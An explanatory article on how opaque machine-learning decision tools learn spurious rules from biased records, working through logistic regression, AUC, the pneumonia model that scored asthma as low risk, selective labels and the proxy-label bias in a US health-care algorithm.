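# Opaque machine-learning decisions and unnoticed errors from biased training records

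## How decision tools learn from past records, and what makes them opaque

Machine-learning decision tools are programs that use records of past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, such as a borrower defaulting, a patient dying or a defendant committing another crime. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use these estimates to decide whom to lend to, admit, interview or release. A tool can learn a *spurious rule*, a pattern that holds in its records but gives the wrong answer for the decision it serves. The spurious rule may go unnoticed if the tool is *opaque*, meaning the people who oversee it cannot read its rules because they are secret or too complex to follow.

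### From application form to decision

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a loan applicant has missed two payments in the past two years, spends 40% of her income on debt and has held her job for three years. These recorded inputs are the *features*. The lender's model combines them into a score, here the estimated probability that she will default. The lender's software refuses the loan if the score is above a threshold of 20%.

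The lender sets the threshold based on its business, not on the records. Suppose a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. Lending then breaks even when one loan in five defaults, so the lender sets the threshold at 20%. A competitor with thinner margins would set a lower threshold and refuse some people the first lender accepts, even with an identical model.

Logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current wave of AI, gets from features to a probability with a weighted sum:

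log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.6 × (missed payments) + 0.25 × (tenths of income spent on debt) − 0.1 × (years in job)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. This applicant's log-odds are −3.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.3 = −1.1. Reversing the logarithm gives odds of about 0.33. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.33 / 1.33, or 25%, and the software refuses her.

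The model uses log-odds because a weighted sum can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Log-odds have no such limits. The weights can confuse people because each one adds the same amount to the log-odds every time, but not to the probability. With no missed payments, this applicant's risk would be 9%. The first missed payment raises it to 15%, and the second to 25%.

### Training, labels and tests

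Software, not a person at the lender, sets the 0.6 by fitting the model to *training records*, past loans for which the lender knows both the features and the outcome. The recorded outcome is the *label*, such as whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within a year. The software starts with arbitrary weights, computes a probability of default for each old loan and adds up a penalty, commonly minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome. For a 25% estimate, the penalty is 1.39 if the borrower defaulted and 0.29 if she repaid. The software then changes the weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats until no small change lowers it further. Larger models have thousands or billions of adjustable numbers instead of these four, but software also fits them by reducing a penalty of this sort.

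The fitting procedure does not test for causes. If borrowers with some feature defaulted less often in the records, fitting will tend to lower that feature's weight, whatever the reason. In their survey *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) pointed out that learning algorithms extract as much signal as possible from each feature they have, and so indirectly model other features that are missing from the data. The labels may also be only a proxy for what people care about, as an arrest is for a crime, and borrowers whom the lender turned away have no repayment label.

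Developers check a trained model on a *test set*, which is a part of the records kept out of training, by comparing the model's predictions with the labels in those records. They keep these records separate because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match its training records almost perfectly and still predict new cases badly. The simplest measure is the share of correct predictions, but it misleads when the outcome is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 95% accurate but identifies none of the defaulters.

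Researchers therefore often report the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a test set might hold two defaulters, with scores of 40% and 15%, and three borrowers who repaid, with scores of 25%, 10% and 5%. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. But a lender that refuses anyone scoring above 20% would then refuse none of the five borrowers instead of two.

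Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) warned in *Interpretable machine learning* that average accuracy is often not enough, because the error may be much higher for a particular class of cases. A test set also usually comes from the same records as the training set, so it shares any flaws in those records.

### Two senses of "biased" records

In the everyday sense, biased records come from prejudiced people. If a firm's managers passed over women for years and the label is "hired", a model that predicts the label well reproduces the managers' bias. Weld worried about a similar problem in predictions of reoffending, where historically biased training data, combined with a crude objective such as overall accuracy, may make a model work unevenly across groups, including people of colour.

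Statisticians use the word "bias" for any distortion that arises from the way an institution chose, treated or measured its cases, even if nobody behaved badly. Murdoch and colleagues described data bias as a mismatch between the collected data and the population of interest, which carries over into the model. In the best-known medical example, a model scored asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients, probably because asthmatics had received such prompt and aggressive treatment that fewer of them died. This example fits the definition only loosely, because the asthmatics in the data did belong to the population of interest. Every entry in such records could be correct, but the records held no information on how the asthmatics would have fared without the extra care.

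The difference matters when checking a tool, because an auditor who compares approval rates by race and sex to look for prejudice has no particular reason to come across a rule about asthma. The two senses can also overlap. Police record a larger share of the offences in a district they patrol more heavily, whether the patrols reflect prejudice or a sensible response to emergency calls.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

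Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* gives the three usual reasons why people cannot read a model's rules. Firms and governments keep some rules secret. Other rules are open to inspection, but the people concerned lack the technical skill to follow them. Some models are so complex that even their builders, who can see every number in them, cannot trace why a case got its score.

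A lender can keep a model with four weights secret as easily as one with four billion. A tool's workings are often secret even from the organisation that uses it, because many organisations buy their tools from outside suppliers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), both UK regulators, surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Third parties supply 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those with high materiality, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Buyers increasingly bargain for transparency about training data, model behaviour and limitations, which suggests that they do not get it by default.

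The same regulators' 2024 survey covered 118 firms, and nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Finextra attributed some of this to third-party systems, so the figure reflects both a lack of skill and a lack of access to how those systems work.

For complexity, Weld offered a usable test. A model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to a feature would change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. Common types of tool differ a good deal:

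| Tool | How it produces a score | Secrecy | Lack of skill | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points scorecard | Adds whole-number points for each feature | Possible | Seldom a barrier | No |
| Boosted-tree ensemble | Adds the outputs of many small decision trees | Possible | Yes, for most users | Yes |
| Neural network | Passes features through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear step between layers | Possible | Yes, for most users | Yes |
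| Language model | Continues a text that contains an instruction and the case documents | Usual when a vendor supplies it | Yes, for nearly all users | Yes, to an extreme degree |

A scorecard is typically a logistic regression with its weights rescaled to whole numbers. On a card where 20 points double the odds, the weight of 0.6 becomes a deduction of 17 points per missed payment, and anyone with the card can work out how one fewer missed payment would have changed the score. The European Central Bank relied on this transparency in a 2026 opinion on the EU's AI rules. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, it proposed that logistic regression in credit scoring should generally not count as "high-risk" AI, the category with the heavier duties. The transparency helps the bank and its supervisor, but not an applicant who never sees the card.

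Boosted trees fail Weld's test even though each tree is easy to read. A tree is a short series of yes/no splits (more than one missed payment? less than two years in the job?) that ends in a small number. The model adds up the numbers from hundreds of trees, and training fits each new tree to the errors the earlier ones left. The effect of a missed payment is therefore spread over many trees and varies with the applicant's other features. The builder can rerun the model with one fewer missed payment to get an applicant's new score, but she can't work out how missed payments affect scores in general by reading the trees one by one.

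Language models are very large neural networks trained to continue text. An employer can give one a CV and a job description and ask for a rating. The model may not have been trained on the employer's own past hires, so there may be no local training records to examine. The relevant records are a huge body of text that the vendor assembled. There is also no fixed list of features, since any phrase in the CV may affect the rating.

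The models banks use are mostly in the middle of the table. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. The banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring and kept neural networks mainly for fraud detection. A few seemed to lack full transparency about how some models reached their results. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), most banks nonetheless said they could explain their systems' decisions in detail, while some could name the risk drivers behind a result but not the detailed process. The banks had no common understanding of what "explainable" means. The ECB published the banks' own accounts without assessing them.

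### How widely organisations use these tools

In 2018, Weld listed existing uses of AI that included credit scoring and predicting whether a bail candidate will commit another crime, but did not count how many lenders or courts used it. Later surveys of lenders and employers give very different totals, depending on whom the surveyors asked and what they counted as AI.

The ECB's figures are at the low end of estimates of AI use by lenders. Use of AI for credit scoring rose between 2023 and 2024, but only about 15 of the 110 banks in the ECB's 2024 data appear to have had such tools, since the ten workshop banks that had them made up about 67% of all the large banks that reported them. The count probably understates the use of learned scores, because Singh and colleagues noted that it remained unclear whether logistic regression is AI under the EU's AI Act. Among financial firms worldwide,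 Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts AI credit risk modelling at 54%, apparently including pilots. In a survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 299 of 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, as IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reported. SAS and Microsoft sell AI systems, so that total should be treated with some caution. In the same survey, 63% of banking leaders said they would accept a black-box model if it performed better than an explainable one.

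Language models are now common in finance, but much less so in lending decisions. In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 82% of banking leaders said their organisations use generative AI, the family that includes language models, for decision-making. None of the ECB's workshop banks used it for credit scoring in 2025; they cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. Most of the gap may arise because "decision-making" covers far more than scoring. The pattern is similar in the UK. In the Bank of England survey, 86% of 196 firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. Generative AI made up 56% of the reported systems. But Lewis Silkin reports that operations and IT had the largest share of deployments, and that fewer than 10% of firms had or planned AI agents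 (software that carries out tasks with some independence) for decisions such as approving customer outcomes.

The hiring figures are less consistent. SHRM (2026), a professional body for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026) gives SHRM's figure for AI in recruiting as 27% and lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses. The figures from hiring managers are much higher, at 73% in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) and nearly 80% in a survey by the résumé company Resume Genius, covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. One possible reason is that a manager who pastes a CV into a chatbot counts as a user even if the HR department has bought no AI tools.

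The same surveys differ even more on rejection without human review. In the WICPA report, 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a person reviews them. In the Resume Genius survey, only 6% said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and another 19% said that it screens some out under rules set by humans, which need not involve learning from past records. HR Dive reported on a survey of nearly 1,400 workers which found that, among companies using AI, 35% reject candidates on its recommendation at any stage of hiring and 39% do so only at the initial stages. Automated rejection clearly happens, but these results vary too widely to show how often, or how much of it comes from language models rather than older screening software.

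## The pneumonia model that scored asthma as a sign of low risk

The asthma rule comes from the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, in which doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Project members published papers on it from the mid-1990s. Later authors tend to cite the account in a 2015 paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, in which Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, looked back on it with Lou and other colleagues.

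### Finding patients who could stay at home

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) aimed to identify as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment would be cheaper, and patients with mild pneumonia would usually be more comfortable at home. A doctor who was unsure about a patient could consult the model. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described the ideal model as one simple enough for a doctor to work through on paper.

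The records came from a commercial database that the company MediQual had compiled to compare hospitals' death rates. They covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia who had left 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. Clinicians on the project chose 46 features they knew or suspected were related to death, including age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and a history of asthma. The team picked 9,847 patients at random for training and kept the other 4,352 for testing.

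The label recorded whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days, so a patient who went home and died there a week later counted as a survivor. The asthma entry was also imprecise, because the database used the same code for patients without asthma and patients whose notes did not mention it.

A more serious limitation for the team's purpose was that the records covered only hospital patients, not people whom a doctor had sent home with pneumonia. None of the 46 features covered treatment either, so a model could not distinguish a patient who survived on an ordinary ward from one who survived because of intensive care.

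### How accurate the models were

Cooper's team compared eight methods, including logistic regression, the method in the loan example, and a program that learned if-then rules. One rule predicted survival for a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. The program generated 738 rules, and a second program selected between 90 and 427 of them, depending on how heavily the team penalised missed deaths. When the selected rules disagreed about a patient, a weighted vote determined the prediction. The neural network was tiny by current standards, with about 600 weights, but took 24 hours to train.

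Only the safest patients could be treated at home, so Cooper and colleagues judged the models on how well they identified low-risk patients rather than on overall accuracy. They adjusted each model to predict survival for a chosen share of the test patients, from 10% to 60%, and counted how many of those patients had died. When the models predicted survival for about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of that group died, with every model. Across the whole range, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The team calculated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and one of the other models would take about 450,000 patients on average.

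The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients whom a model labelled low-risk. The rule learner met this target when the team penalised a missed death 30 times as heavily as a survivor wrongly labelled high-risk. Ambrosino and colleagues reported that the resulting rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, of whom 15 died. The rules were right about only 45% of all test patients, because they labelled most survivors high-risk.

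Caruana and colleagues described a much larger difference between the methods. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was about 0.02, which is more consistent with the 1997 results.

The large gap probably came from a later dataset. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, reported AUCs of 0.863 for their best neural network and 0.774 for logistic regression, using 2,287 patients from a newer study. These models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure.

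That gap is weak evidence that readable models are much less accurate, because most of it seems to come from one poor logistic regression model. The model scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases but 0.774 with 1,601, and the 2005 paper suggests that the method of choosing its variables may have caused the drop. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851 on the same test patients, which was not significantly different from the network's score.

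### The asthma rule and the decision to reject the network

On one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule reflected a real pattern in the records, because asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care and did well there. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. If doctors had used a model with this rule to help decide whom to treat at home, asthma would have counted in favor of sending a patient home.

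There is good evidence that the pattern existed. Two decades later, Caruana's team fitted a new, additive model to the 14,199 patients, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. That model accounted for age and dozens of other features, so the pattern probably did not arise just because the asthmatics were younger.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Caruana's team told the story without giving figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care, and the 46 features could not have shown this. Asthmatics may also have gone to hospital sooner because they were used to watching their breathing. If so, they might have kept some of their advantage even if treated at home, and the rule would have been less wrong than the story suggests. But a serious lung condition is unlikely to make pneumonia safer to treat at home.

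The project's goal was a clinical trial in which a model would predict patients' risk before doctors decided whether to admit them. The neural network was a strong candidate because it was the most accurate model. The team decided that it was too risky to use on real patients, even though they knew several ways to deal with asthma:

- They could retrain the network without any asthmatics, although it would then have no basis for predicting their risk.
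- They could remove the asthma feature. But wheezing and chronic lung disease were also among the features, and the network might have used them to work out who probably had asthma.
- They could relabel the asthmatics in the training records as deaths, to reflect the care they had needed. As Caruana and colleagues conceded, this confuses care with death.

The team was more worried about faults they had not found. The network had learned from the same sort of records as the rule learner and was more accurate, so it might have picked up other dangerous patterns that never appeared as a rule. Caruana gave pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

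Cooper and colleagues raised a version of this worry in 1997, writing that it was difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it had learned, or to modify it to add medical expertise missing from the data. The team went ahead with models they could read, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

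Rejecting an accurate model can also do harm if doctors using its replacement send home more patients who need hospital care or admit more who don't. In 2005, Cooper, Caruana and colleagues estimated that each percentage-point reduction in admissions of pneumonia patients from US emergency departments would save about $89 million a year. They concluded that it was important to seek the highest possible predictive performance.

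Still, I think the team's decision was reasonable given what they knew. They had found one potentially lethal pattern, they had no good way to search the network for others, and the 1997 comparison suggested that a readable model would be nearly as accurate. But a readable model still took time to check. The final rule sets in the 1997 paper had 204 rules on average, and somebody had to read them and notice that one was medically absurd.

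### What short versions of the story get wrong

Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural network had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the network certainly had too. This is a sensible inference, since the pattern was strong enough for several other methods to find, but nobody reported seeing the rule in the network. Readers of a short version of this story could easily believe, wrongly, that researchers caught the network sending asthmatics home.

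The team rejected the network before any trial, so it was never used to treat a real patient and no asthmatic died because of it. A rule learner and a logistic regression both learned the same thing, so the fault was not peculiar to neural networks. The network differed only in that the team could not easily see or correct what it had learned.

In the 1995 and 1997 papers, asthma appears only in the lists of features. Both papers give the same two examples of learned rules, one about young patients with adequate blood oxygen and the other about patients with very low blood pressure. The 35 rules in the 2005 paper used 22 variables, none of which appears to be asthma. *The use of physician domain knowledge to improve the learning* (Ambrosino and Buchanan, 1999) addressed the use of doctors' knowledge to improve rule-based models, so researchers were discussing the general problem of correcting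 learned rules well before 2015. The 2015 paper is a first-hand account of the asthma rule, but it was written about twenty years after the events.

### An invented example of what the rule could cost

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma. The asthmatics all go to intensive care, and 50 of them die. Of the other 9,000 patients, 990 die.

The odds of death are 50/950, or 0.053, for the asthmatics and 990/8,010, or 0.124, for the others. The natural logarithms of these odds are −2.94 and −2.09. A logistic regression with asthma as its only feature would therefore learn:

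log-odds of death = −2.09 − 0.85 × (asthma)

Here asthma is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for everyone else. The model predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics and 11% for the others, exactly matching the rates in the records. A test set from the same hospital would confirm both figures.

Now suppose that 250 of the asthmatics and 1,350 of the others would have died if the hospital had sent them home:

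| Group | Patients | Deaths in hospital | Deaths if sent home | Lives saved by admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 250 (25%) | 200 |
| Others | 9,000 | 990 (11%) | 1,350 (15%) | 360 |

If the hospital needs to free 1,000 beds and sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it will choose the asthmatics, and 200 more people will die. If it sent home 1,000 typical patients from the other group instead, 40 more would die. The hospital should compare how much admission helps each patient, but the model only estimates how patients do once admitted. Asthmatics are the worst group to send home because they benefit most from being in hospital, which is also why their predicted risk is the lowest.

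A logistic regression fitted to the deaths at home would give asthma a weight of +0.64 instead of −0.85. But the hospital can't fit that model, because its records contain only the deaths in hospital.

In a model with many features, the asthma weight would matter most for patients near the cut-off. Suppose the hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 1%. A patient whose other features give her a predicted risk of 2% would stay in hospital, but if a history of asthma lowered that to 0.9%, the hospital would send her home. Changing the asthma weight to zero would return her predicted risk to 2%.

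Giving asthma a weight of zero would not protect every asthmatic. A patient whose other features gave him a predicted risk of 0.5% would still go home, although going home would be more dangerous for him than for patients without asthma who had the same score. A large enough positive weight would keep him in hospital, but the hospital could not work out how large from its own records. A doctor would have to estimate the weight from medical knowledge, or the hospital would need data on patients treated elsewhere.

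### A wrong rule or the wrong question

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argued in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that people have misdiagnosed this case. They saw the core problem as a mismatch between the model's training and its intended use, rather than a bad rule or distorted data. The model's developers had trained it to predict how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but wanted to use it to predict how likely the patient was to survive if sent home.

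In the invented example, an asthmatic's risk of death is 5% under usual hospital care and 25% at home. The model's 5% is wrong only if somebody reads it as the risk at home. Lasko and colleagues also describe this in causal terms. The users were asking what would happen if they intervened to change a patient's care, but the model could only predict what happens when care continues as usual.

More records of the same kind would not have helped. Cooper's team found in 1997 that their network's error rate barely improved beyond about 3,000 training cases. Records from a million hospital patients would only make a model's estimate of the 5% more precise and would provide no information about the 25%.

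The original researchers, Ambrosino and colleagues, pointed out in 1995 that because the database contained only hospital patients, any model trained on it learned to predict death in hospital. They therefore called their two predictions "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "treat at home" and "admit". They also stated that using these predictions to decide whom to admit required assuming that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would not have a higher one at home.

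Cooper and colleagues made much the same assumption in 1997 and explained why they could not avoid it. The ideal data would come from a trial that assigned patients at random to home or hospital, but that would be unethical because it would send some severely ill people home. They suggested instead randomly choosing which doctors had access to the model, then comparing how the two groups' patients fared.

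Lasko's team complained that Caruana's 2015 paper did not address this assumption and only changed the model weights that looked wrong. Later authors who cited only that paper drew further mistaken lessons, such as that machine learning had picked up subtle patterns and missed vital context.

The objection is right about what kind of error this was, and it exposes a weakness in correcting models by hand. An editor will only change weights that look odd. Suppose heart failure raises the risk of death in hospital from 11% to 13%, because extra care offsets most of the danger, but patients with heart failure would have a 30% risk at home. The model would give heart failure a small positive weight. A doctor would expect heart failure to raise the risk and would probably leave the weight alone, even though it badly understates the danger of sending these patients home.

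But the criticism of Caruana's team goes a little too far. They did write that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised, which is the distinction Lasko's team wanted. They also noted that varying patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. The general assumption had been in print since 1995, but stating it had not revealed any group of patients for whom it failed. A readable rule revealed one, and Lasko and colleagues themselves credited the 2015 work with showing the value of interpretable models for this reason.

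The two interpretations call for different remedies. To fix a bad rule, the developers should use a model they can read and correct. If the model was answering the wrong question, they need records of what happens to patients at home. Inspecting the model costs less than collecting those records and can catch gross errors such as the asthma rule, but only outcomes at home could reveal the heart failure problem.

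The project later used such records, and the 2,287 patients in the 2005 paper included people whom doctors had treated at home as well as in hospital. The new label also partly fixed the asthma problem, since the case of an asthmatic who went to intensive care with respiratory failure and survived would now count as a dire outcome. An asthmatic who went there only as a precaution and recovered would still look low-risk.

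Even these records could not show how patients treated in hospital would have done at home. Doctors had treated 280 of the 686 test patients at home, and five of them had a dire outcome. The neural network would have sent 394 home, of whom five also had a dire outcome, but 132 of the 394 had actually been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues assumed that these 132 would have had the same outcomes at home. In support, they cited a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. However, that trial tested a different model, and it tested the predictions as advice to doctors, not as a replacement for their decisions.

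## How past decisions distort the records

The asthma rule came from one kind of distortion, in which treatment changed the outcomes that hospitals recorded. Past decisions also affect whose outcomes reach the records, what the label measures and which features have recorded values. Once an organisation uses a model, the model's decisions affect later records too.

### Treatment changes the outcome

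When a model's features leave out treatment, a condition that prompts effective treatment can look protective. In the pneumonia data, this probably happened with other conditions besides asthma. Caruana and colleagues' additive model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

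Withholding treatment distorts records in the opposite direction. Suppose doctors end life support for a comatose patient because they expect no recovery. She dies, and nobody can know whether she would have woken. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a case study of recovery after cardiac arrest, showed that models trained with different labels for such patients could perform about equally well on patients with known outcomes, yet give drastically different predictions for patients with unknown ones. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes judging models on the uncertain cases against experts' guesses of what would have happened. This is better than ignoring those patients, but the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to end life support.

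### Selective labels

Many institutions see outcomes only for the people they let through. Suppose a college wants to predict which applicants would drop out. It admitted 400 of its last 1,000 applicants, and 40 of them (10%) dropped out. Suppose also that 180 of the 600 rejected applicants (30%) would have dropped out, although the college has no way to observe this. The rate among all applicants is a weighted average:

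rate among all = (share admitted × rate among admitted) + (share rejected × rate among rejected)

This gives 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%, or 22%. Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error:

rate among admitted − rate among all = share rejected × (rate among admitted − rate among rejected)

Here the error is 0.6 × (10% − 30%), or −12 percentage points. It disappears only if the college admits everyone or if its decisions are unrelated to who drops out. The better the admissions staff are at rejecting applicants who would drop out, the less representative their records become.

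Selection can distort the weights as well as the overall rate. Suppose the staff admitted applicants with low grades only after an outstanding interview, and didn't record how the interviews went:

| Applicants | Would drop out, among all | Dropped out, among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| High grades | 65 of 500 (13%) | 35 of 350 (10%) |
| Low grades | 155 of 500 (31%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

A model trained on the admitted students would learn that grades make no difference. If the college then replaced the interviews with the model, it would treat applicants with a 31% risk the same as those with a 13% risk. Comparing groups within the admitted students would not reveal the problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this the naive way to measure disparities, since it uses labels only from people the institution accepted.

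The records would have been much less misleading if the staff had relied only on recorded features. Admitted and rejected applicants with the same features would have dropped out at the same rate on average if all had been admitted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two formal conditions for an exact estimate. Among people with the same recorded features, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and people with every combination of features must have some chance of selection. If the decision-maker also saw unrecorded information, the records may narrow the estimate only to a range.

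According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), even the second condition rarely holds, because people whom every decision-maker would readily reject never enter the labelled data.

### How selection can reverse a ranking

Selective labels can make a model worse than guessing for the people left out. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm the syndrome only with an invasive test. Only some cases show clearly on an ECG, so a doctor may still order the test after a normal ECG because of the patient's symptoms or a blood result.

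The following invented numbers show what this does to the records:

| ECG | Have the disease, among all | Among tested patients | Among untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 30 of 75 (40%) | 20 of 925 (2%) |
| Abnormal | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Doctors test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, but test patients with a normal one only when something else worries them. A model given only the ECG and trained on the tested patients will learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk, which is true of those patients but badly wrong for everyone else.

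Schubert's team derived the effect from Bayes' rule. For patients with the same ECG:

odds of hidden disease if tested = odds among all such patients × (chance of a test with hidden disease ÷ chance of a test without it)

For a normal ECG in the example, the odds are 50/950 × (0.60 ÷ 0.047), or about 0.67, which is a probability of 40%.

The team then looked for the effect in emergency-department records from a US hospital. They trained three ECG models to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days, using data from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, the invasive test. The models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. The team also applied them to 65,854 visits by patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. For those visits, the AUCs for a major cardiac event within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 of guessing.

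The change of outcome could explain part of this drop, because not every missed case leads to a cardiac event and some events have other causes. It can't explain all of it, because models trained to detect three types of heart attack, using data from a Chongqing hospital, scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and the same outcome. A model trained in the same way to detect unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it ranked safest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it ranked riskiest.

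### Proxy labels

A developer who can't observe the outcome people care about often predicts something easier to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-documented example, a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing support and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

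The programmes were for patients with complex health needs, but the tool's label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The team obtained the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for research on a proprietary tool, they also knew its inputs and label and could link the scores to later medical records.

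The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

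The tool looked fair when judged by how well it predicted costs. Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. The bias arose because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of spending underestimated how ill Black patients were. The team suggested several possible reasons for the lower spending, including transport, competing demands from work or childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

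To test the effect of the label, the team trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, again without race. They then examined the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
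| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme's purpose is to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

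The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses. If Black patients had less access to care, the count probably understated their illness, and the true gap was larger than the one the team measured. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed a gap in the same direction. Obermeyer's team accepted the programmes' assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most, which resembles the pneumonia project's assumption about patients at home.

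Extra features can make a proxy problem worse. For example, one of two patients with the same diagnoses may have had higher medical bills last year because she lives near a clinic and goes often. Her past bills help to predict her future bills, so a model that predicts costs will rank her higher even though she is no sicker. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that, in simple models, a developer should leave out a feature if its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs after accounting for the other features.

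They tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. One cost model used 150 predictors, and a simpler one used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the simpler model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and enrolled more Black patients. However, a developer who has only the proxy can't check the correlation with the true outcome and has to make assumptions about it.

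### Labels that record a judgement

Sometimes the label is a person's opinion. A model trained on past hiring decisions learns whom managers chose, not who would have done the job well. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example. Obermeyer and colleagues noted that racial and gender biases also affect supervisors' ratings of existing staff, which may seem a better label.

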